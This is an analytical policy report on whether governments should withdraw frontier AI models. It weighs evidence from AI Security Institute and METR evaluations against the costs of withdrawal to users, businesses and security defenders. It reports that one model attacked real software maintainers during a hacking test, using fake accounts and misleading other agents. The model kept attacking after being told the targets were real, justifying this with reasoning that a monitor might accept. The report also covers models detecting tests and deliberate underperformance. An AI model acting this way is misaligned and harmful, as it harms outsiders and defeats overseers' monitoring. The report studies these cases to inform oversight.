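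Anthropic's pause is a good test of this. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before Amodei said that the company's misuse filters needed to improve, and Fable depends on its safeguards to be safe for general use. The filters may be good enough for Fable 5.2 and inadequate only for a stronger model, and Anthropic quite likely thinks so. But that is a claim about a deployed model, and Anthropic could support it with evidence such as how often attackers now get past the filters. A company could ask of every model it offers whether it would release that model today, given what it now knows. If it would not, the only reason left to keep the model is the disruption that withdrawing it would cause.

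### Who checks the companies

Each developer sets the thresholds for its own models, runs most of the tests and makes money if the results are favourable. It can also change the thresholds. Since its previous report, Anthropic has changed two of them, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its August report. The changes may well have been improvements, but when a company both sets and applies a standard, somebody else needs to check it. The August report also includes Claude's review of the loss-of-control assessment, which can hardly be considered independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

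METR's work at Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal data on released and unreleased models, though Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic redacted some material, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, but it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low is somewhat reassuring for governments, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

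In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, machine-learning researcher Fazl Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had released too little information for outsiders to judge how likely the model was to cause harm. When a company publishes so little about a model it withholds, outsiders cannot check whether its deployed models would pass the same test.

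Some employees share these doubts, and staff have resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety in recent months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, regards current models as low-risk but thinks later ones may not be. That view therefore supports limits on training more than withdrawal.

Even Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. This agreement is some evidence for the company's conclusions, since neither a departing employee nor a hostile reviewer has much reason to flatter it. The evidence is weaker for rare catastrophes, because outside critics rely mostly on the companies' own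 tests.

Anthropic has begun letting outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require them. They would be especially useful if they also reviewed deployed models, because few people inside a company have a reason to reassess a product that is selling well.

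## What governments and independent testers have found

Governments and a few private organisations also test frontier models, so regulators don't have to rely entirely on what the companies report. Their strongest evidence of danger concerns hacking. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and older. Many of the AI-assisted attacks that security agencies now see involve open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

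### Who tests the models, and with what access

AISI, a research organisation inside the UK government's science and technology department, gets more access from developers than ordinary customers do. In November 2026 it spent four days testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). When AISI investigated Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, its researchers could read the model's full chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts. But they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model, so they could only suggest why it behaved as it did.

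METR's access varies between jobs. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic's case on misalignment was much more limited than its eleven weeks inside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

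The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, works with developers mainly through voluntary agreements. It has reviewed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The EU's AI Office depends less on developers' willingness to cooperate because it is part of the European Commission, which can inspect a model and restrict access to it under the AI Act.

AISI said its December results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to AISI's results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. None of these statements includes a recommendation to withdraw a model. A test of ability couldn't justify withdrawal by itself, because it doesn't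 measure how much the safeguards prevent or what users would lose.

### Two models that broke into a hardened network

AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The range's designers had planted a route for the attacker to find.

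AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted attack route. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for general business, administration and research, and automatic protection on its computers. Each model started with a connection to the network but no passwords. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

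| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If it succeeded less than 78% of the time under these conditions, the chance of such a run would be below 5% (0.78^12 is about 0.05). As well as applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the systems in front of them, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

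The conditions still differed from a real attack in many ways, and most of the differences made the models' task easier:

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | Overstates the danger of the public version, but suits a stolen copy |
| No security staff watching or responding | Overstates |
| A router error let the models act as if they were already inside the network | Overstates |
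| One Windows protection switched off, and software updates from before September 2026 | Overstates |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there was less to search but there were fewer ways in |
| No internet access | Probably understates |
| No human helping, and room for better agent software and bigger budgets | Understates |

AISI takes the last row seriously. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

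The lack of defenders is probably the most important gap, and its size depends on the target. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into the networks of two real organisations. The water utility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organisation received alerts and did not act on them. A network like the government organisation's is not much safer than one without defenders.

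Some evidence also suggests that the models are worse at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evading detection, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. So the Zero Energy result is good evidence that either Astra model could take over a decently built network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that it could take over one with alert staff.

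The most useful missing figure for a decision on withdrawal is how often someone could get an Astra model to do this with its safeguards running. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. OpenAI's refusal figures don't provide that rate either, because an attacker would need the model to cooperate for many hours while the account was automatically monitored.

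Longer attacks give monitors more time to catch them. If monitors had a 10% chance of catching an attack in each hour, independently of the other hours, they would stop about 80% of attacks that last the median 15.4 hours (1 − 0.9^15.4), but only about 43% of those as fast as the best run. If models keep getting faster, monitoring that is good enough today could become inadequate. A regulator could test the monitoring directly by repeating the exercise on the public version of the model, from an ordinary customer's account.

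### Claude Mythos 5's conduct in a July 2026 test

Zero Energy measured what models can do when a tester asks them to attack. An earlier AISI test produced evidence of a model attacking people nobody had asked it to attack.

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the models ran without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports 19 unsanctioned attacks, 17 of them involving Mythos 5.

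In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software to reach the people who use it. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to mislead other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

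During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before it submitted the code.
2. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
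3. They let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no harm.
4. They separately asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

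Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the bad arguments they identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards against the remaining risk, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false excuse. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

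AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they had a hacking challenge to solve and could attack outsiders to get ahead:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
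| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI's results conflict with OpenAI's own tests over which of the company's two models behaves worse. In OpenAI's shortcut test, Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never did, but in AISI's scenarios Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because the tests created different incentives to misbehave. But a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was clearly better behaved.

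### When models recognise a test

The percentages in AISI's table may be too high or too low because the models' reasoning often includes comments that a situation looks artificial.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, in which case the test overstates how often it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%.

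A test can understate the danger if a model holds back when it detects signs that its behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible test in only 2% of runs. This was much more common with the Claude models released after it, so AISI can't tell whether their low attack rates reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests. GPT-5.5 didn't reach the final stage in any run, but practical obstacles were usually what stopped it, so it might have done so with an easier target.

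Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against discounting a model's attack because its output describes the situation as a simulation. They seem right, because Mythos 5 generated the same claim about real people in July. A model that produces this justification in tests could also produce it outside them.

How strongly this supports withdrawing Mythos 5 is less clear. All of the evidence comes from hacking challenges, and most customers don't have a model spend hours trying and failing to break into something. Anthropic also offered the model only by invitation, for defensive security work. But the invited customers are the ones most likely to give it tasks like AISI's, and Mythos 5 lacks filters like Fable 5's. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so it presumably has the flaw too, but its filters should block much of the hacking.

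If customers can move from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 with little trouble, they lose very little when Anthropic retires the older model, so even a small reduction in risk would justify retiring it. The doubt about test recognition is a reason not to treat Mythos 5.1 as proven safe, but only a weak reason to keep Mythos 5.

### Biology: plans and laboratory work

Results from trials with novices differ depending on whether the task is to write a plan or carry it out. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI models and the internet as with the internet alone. But in Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete all the core tasks than those without it.

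The laboratory trial is the better guide to real danger, but its result is less reassuring than it appears. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site's researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances. The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect because so few people finished the whole sequence.

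The trial also understates present danger because of its age. But the participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, so success was easier than it would be in a real attack. All of them were novices, and a model might help a trained biologist more, because the biologist can notice its mistakes.

The evidence doesn't support withdrawing a model for biological risk, but it doesn't show that the newest models are safe in this respect either.

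### Attacks and accidents in actual use

Until the autumn of 2026, officials expected AI to cause more cyberattacks but could not yet see the increase. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing security fixes at a record rate in September, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

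Later that month the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent software originally written for testing defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

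The NCSC attributes the rise largely to the availability of this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which programs use a model on its developer's servers, and an illegal reseller sells that access without permission. Withdrawing a closed model would cut off the resellers' customers, who could then switch to an open-weight model. The attackers were also exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC says good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

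So the rise is evidence of harm from AI, but only weak evidence that the most capable closed models add risk. This could change, because the attacks the NCSC describes don't require the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. If criminals gained similar abilities, good basic security would no longer be enough.

Open-weight models may reach that level soon. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal tests, and the gap was narrower in later tests. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether they will match closed models' more recent jumps in ability. If they do, withdrawing a closed model for its hacking ability would give defenders some months to prepare and then lose most of its value.

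There are also reports of more ambitious attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which AI did almost all of the work. It also cites suspected Chinese operations against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that argues for more spending on AI for cyber offence and defence, so its view that these episodes have changed everything deserves some caution.

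The best-documented cases of models causing accidental damage happened during tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet.

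In one respect, these accidents make the danger to ordinary customers look greater than it is, because the models ran without their cyber safeguards and had instructions to hack something. But customers also make configuration mistakes, and they may not search their records as carefully as Anthropic did. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. That is fairly good evidence about Anthropic's own testing and training, but weak evidence about what happens on customers' machines.

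The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause the worst outcome, escaping human control, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. That judgement predates every model AISI tested in the summer and autumn. AISI's tests don't refute it, because breaking into one network is much easier than escaping human control for good, but they make it unsafe to apply the judgement to the models of December 2026 without checking it again.

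### What a failure to find danger can show

Failing a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. A model that breaks into a network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may have lacked the ability, or may have had a poor prompt, too little time or bad luck. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. A model might also deliberately underperform or refuse part of the task. Except for a real lack of ability, all of these causes make a model look safer than it is.

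A model that fails all of ten independent runs could still have a success rate of almost 26%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, that would cost about $50,000, which is cheap for a government, although 300 runs of 15 hours each need a lot of computers. Even a 1% success rate may not be low enough, because a determined attacker can keep trying.

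Tests of behaviour are less mature than tests of ability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls them "still nascent", because they have to establish what a model will do, not only what it can do. Short tests are especially likely to miss problems that develop over long tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only after Anthropic had begun monitored internal use, even though the company had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use. The institute argues that control should depend more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

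Models already in service suit that approach because their use produces far more evidence in a week than a tester can produce in a year. Users also give them real tasks, which a model is less likely to treat as tests. But developers hold nearly all the records of this use, and customers' privacy limits who may read them. A regulator could require each developer to search its records for specific kinds of conduct, such as attacks on outsiders, and let an independent tester check a sample of the results.

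## What users, businesses and security defenders would lose

People who use a model properly would lose something if it were withdrawn, so good evidence that it is dangerous isn't enough to decide whether to withdraw it. How much they would lose depends on how suddenly access ends and which other models remain.

A sudden withdrawal causes a one-off disruption. Software that calls the model stops working, and staff have to find a replacement, rewrite the instructions they had tuned for the old model and check the new one's output. The lasting loss is the difference between what people could do with the old model and what they can do without it.

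| | One-off cost | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model withdrawn | Its users switch to a rival | Small, if the rival is nearly as good |
| All above-cap models withdrawn | Everyone switches at once, to weaker models | Large, until models below the cap catch up |

### Why a cap makes the loss last

Developers normally retire a model after they have released a better one. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for the first 451, the longest run of any model since the original. Its replacement, GPT-5, scores much higher on Epoch AI's capability index, so people who lost GPT-4o could immediately use a more capable model.

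Under a compute cap, a developer that withdraws an above-cap model can't train an equally large successor. Its customers must wait until better algorithms let a model below the cap do the same work. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor each year, the wait in years is ln(old model's compute ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly factor). The compute figures here are the rough outside estimates given earlier:

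| Model withdrawn | Cap | Wait at 3 times a year | Wait at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 10^24 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Claude Mythos 5 (1.3 × 10^27 FLOP) | 10^24 | 6.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10^27 | 3 months | 6 weeks |

The wait for an equivalent model starts when the developer trained the old one, so part of it may have passed before the withdrawal. Users could still go without an equivalent for years under MIRI's cap, but hardly at all under Aguirre's. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on efficient training, which would lengthen the wait. A small model that matches the withdrawn one may be just as dangerous, in which case the safety gained by the withdrawal would fade as users regained what they had lost.

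### When access stopped suddenly

The best-studied withdrawal of a chatbot happened in Italy in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the data-protection authority. Several studies used public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to see how programmers' output changed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that programmers affiliated with an organisation were half as likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Their releases soon recovered, and their total activity on GitHub didn't fall noticeably. Programmers without an affiliation showed no clear effect, so the ban may have affected businesses more than hobbyists.

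*Beyond Code* (2025) found a longer-lasting loss. Italian developers' output was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ChatGPT ban began. Experienced developers became slightly less productive at routine work such as debugging. The studies cover different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement. The 2023 version of ChatGPT may also have wasted beginners' time on problems it couldn't solve.

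The 2024 study also found tentative evidence that Italians got around the ban with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. That reduced their losses and made the ban less effective. A VPN would not help if a developer switched a model off worldwide.

These results probably understate how much people would lose from a ban now, because agents can carry out long tasks largely on their own. In 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and programmers mostly pasted its answers in by hand.

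Newer evidence comes from *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers. It compares their timing with automated trading on two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. During OpenAI outages, traders launched 76% as many new programs on Base as usual (margin of error 59% to 99%). Two days after an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders launching new programs was still 12% below normal. Programs already running kept trading as before.

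Blockchain trading is an unusual business, and everyone in an outage expects the service to return within hours. But the difference between using a model to write software and using it to run software probably matters in other businesses too. Code that a model helped write keeps working after the model is withdrawn, but a product that calls the model for every customer stops. This would have happened to any company relying on Fable 5 alone when access ended in June 2026.

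### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers. Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end access in February, and it did.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. In 402 (27%), people expressed some emotional attachment, such as companionship. Others wrote that they had put a lot of effort into fitting the model into their work, and one called losing access without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers in particular resented losing the right to choose their own tools.

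*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English. One person compared the change to losing a companion, while another found the new model worse at reasoning and wanted the old one kept as an option.

Posts from a protest campaign can't show how common these losses were among ChatGPT's users. The protesters may also have been wrong about what had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models were colder and rejected it. It interprets the protest as grief over a replacement rather than a considered judgement about lost abilities.

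The grief is still a harm, and a regulator should expect it. But a researcher cited in the same paper warns that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Loud protest is therefore weak evidence that a model is valuable, and could be a sign of one of its dangers.

The announced retirement went through, although the earlier, unannounced one had failed. Advance notice may have helped, but users had also had six months to get used to GPT-5 by then.

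### What the benefits are worth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, they estimated that access was worth an average of $124.50 a month per user, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users as of March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual total at $183 billion in July, with more users but a slightly lower value per user.

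A minority of users account for most of this value. The median user would give up AI for $11.40 a month, and at that value for every user, the total would be about $16 billion a year. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, so the total depends heavily on the researchers' choice of $500 as the highest offer. Many of them would presumably have refused more, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most.

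The question was also about losing every AI tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people use 2.6 products on average, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users don't differ significantly in how much they value AI. Most people would therefore lose far less than the headline figure if one model were withdrawn. Even if every above-cap model were withdrawn, consumers would keep the smaller ones. If they did lose the full $183 billion, the break-even risk in the earlier example would rise only from 0.8% to 1.4% a year.

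Company revenue is a poorer guide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion for 2025, but this figure comes from a mid-2025 forecast, excludes sales to businesses and is now well out of date. Revenue also measures the developer's loss rather than society's. If customers move to a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. If there is no rival to move to, customers lose more than they were paying, since they wouldn't have paid unless the model was worth more to them than its price.

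Economists disagree most about productivity. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by less than 0.66% over ten years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* explains that his method limits the gain by the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI can do. The method's weakness is that it relies on a guess about which tasks those are, and models can now do many more tasks than when he made the estimate.

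In an economy of about $30 trillion, Acemoglu's upper limit of 0.66% is about $200 billion a year, close to the estimate of consumer value. Adding the two would count some value twice, because nearly half of the users in the survey use AI for work.

*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu with Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the consumer survey and expects massive productivity gains. Brynjolfsson argues that these gains already appear in official American figures, which showed 3.7% growth in one quarter and about 403,000 fewer jobs than first reported. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that these data are noisy, that data centre spending could explain the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

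In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, that the first signs of a productivity gain had appeared in the national figures, and that the economist Jason Furman now agreed. By November, Furman was calling the signs "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

If the gains so far are small, a suspension of a few months would do little damage to the economy as a whole. A withdrawal lasting years could do more, because even optimists expect most of the gains to come later, as businesses reorganise their work around AI.

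### The defenders' argument

Withdrawing a model from security teams can also put other people at risk. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. If defenders lose the model while attackers keep something similar, break-ins could become more common.

Suppose defenders find flaws ten times as fast as attackers do, and so find 91% of them first. A government then withdraws the best models. Defenders obey and slow to a fifth of their old speed, while attackers switch to an open-weight model and slow only to half. Defenders are now four times as fast as attackers and find 80% of the flaws first, so the attackers' share has risen from 9% to 20%. Withdrawal could still reduce attacks for a short time, because attackers would also take longer to find each flaw. If both sides slowed down equally, their shares wouldn't change.

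These numbers are invented, but attackers often do have an alternative. About a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, Schneier (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5, a model on general sale, comparable to Claude Mythos. A smaller, cheaper model could apparently do as well with more help from its user.

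The largest body of evidence on how defenders benefit comes from those partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month or so, about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

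Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. A suspension of a few weeks might do very little harm to the security of their software, since they already had more reports than they could handle. But the figures date from early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw, so the backlog may have looked worse than it was.

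Models can also help with repairs. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those companies could change their own code without waiting for volunteers. Defenders could therefore keep much of the benefit if only the strongest model were withdrawn, but far less if Opus 4.7 and comparable models were also withdrawn.

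### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The work stalled because nobody then knew a practical way to exploit the flaw and the security team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't cause other problems.

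On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated the flaw's full danger, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Google's security company Wiz sent its own findings later that month. The Foundation made fixing the flaw its top security priority, and the fixes came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do.

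Defenders had a head start of about ten weeks, but word of PHP2Shell leaked before the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports millions of attempts by 22 October, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks had taken services offline.

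SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, in conditions that favoured the attacker. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a US government-linked network. PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the October fixes had been incomplete.

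Withdrawing frontier models in that period would have been badly timed, because attackers already knew where to look and defenders still had related flaws to find and fixes to check. The episode is weaker evidence for keeping any particular model. Calif said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did. Three teams found the same fault, so losing one model would probably not have prevented the discovery. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with revealing the full danger. AI-assisted research also creates extra work for defenders. Since July the PHP team had worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

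### Ways to reduce the cost

Advance notice of a withdrawal mainly reduces the one-off cost, because customers can test a replacement while the old model still works. It also prolongs the danger. If the model's expected harm about equals its value to users, an extra month of notice has almost no net cost. If the expected harm is twice that value, and the model is worth $100 billion a year to its users, each month of notice has a net cost of about $8 billion. That may still be less than the cost of breaking thousands of companies' software overnight.

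Giving advance notice of a withdrawal is a bad idea when someone has just published a jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous ability, because misusers would learn how long they had left to use it. The developer could tighten its safeguards immediately and end access to the model later.

When a developer automatically redirects requests to a weaker model, customers' products keep running, though the answers may be worse. Someone who wants help with a letter may hardly notice. But Mozilla's experience suggests that a security team might find only a tenth as many flaws, though the two Firefox versions weren't a controlled comparison. If all above-cap models had to go, a government could withdraw them in stages, starting with the most dangerous, so that users moved to weaker models gradually.

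Hospitals are obvious candidates for an exemption where doctors rely on a model for urgent work. Many medical AI tools, such as those that read scans, wouldn't need an exemption because they are small specialised models far below any cap. For other tools, the exemption would have to cover the software supplier and the company that runs the model, because hospitals rarely run frontier models themselves. Limiting the exemption to particular uses, such as summarising patients' records, would leave few opportunities for misuse.

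Exemptions for defenders could build on existing programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, which must each meet security requirements. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Small teams and volunteers may struggle to qualify, although programmes supported by AI companies and charities did help the PHP project.

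An exemption works best when the danger is misuse, because the developer can choose trustworthy users. It helps much less when the danger is the model's own behavior. Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a hacking exercise, and security teams would give an exempted model similar exercises. They would need to run it without open internet access or use a better-behaved model.

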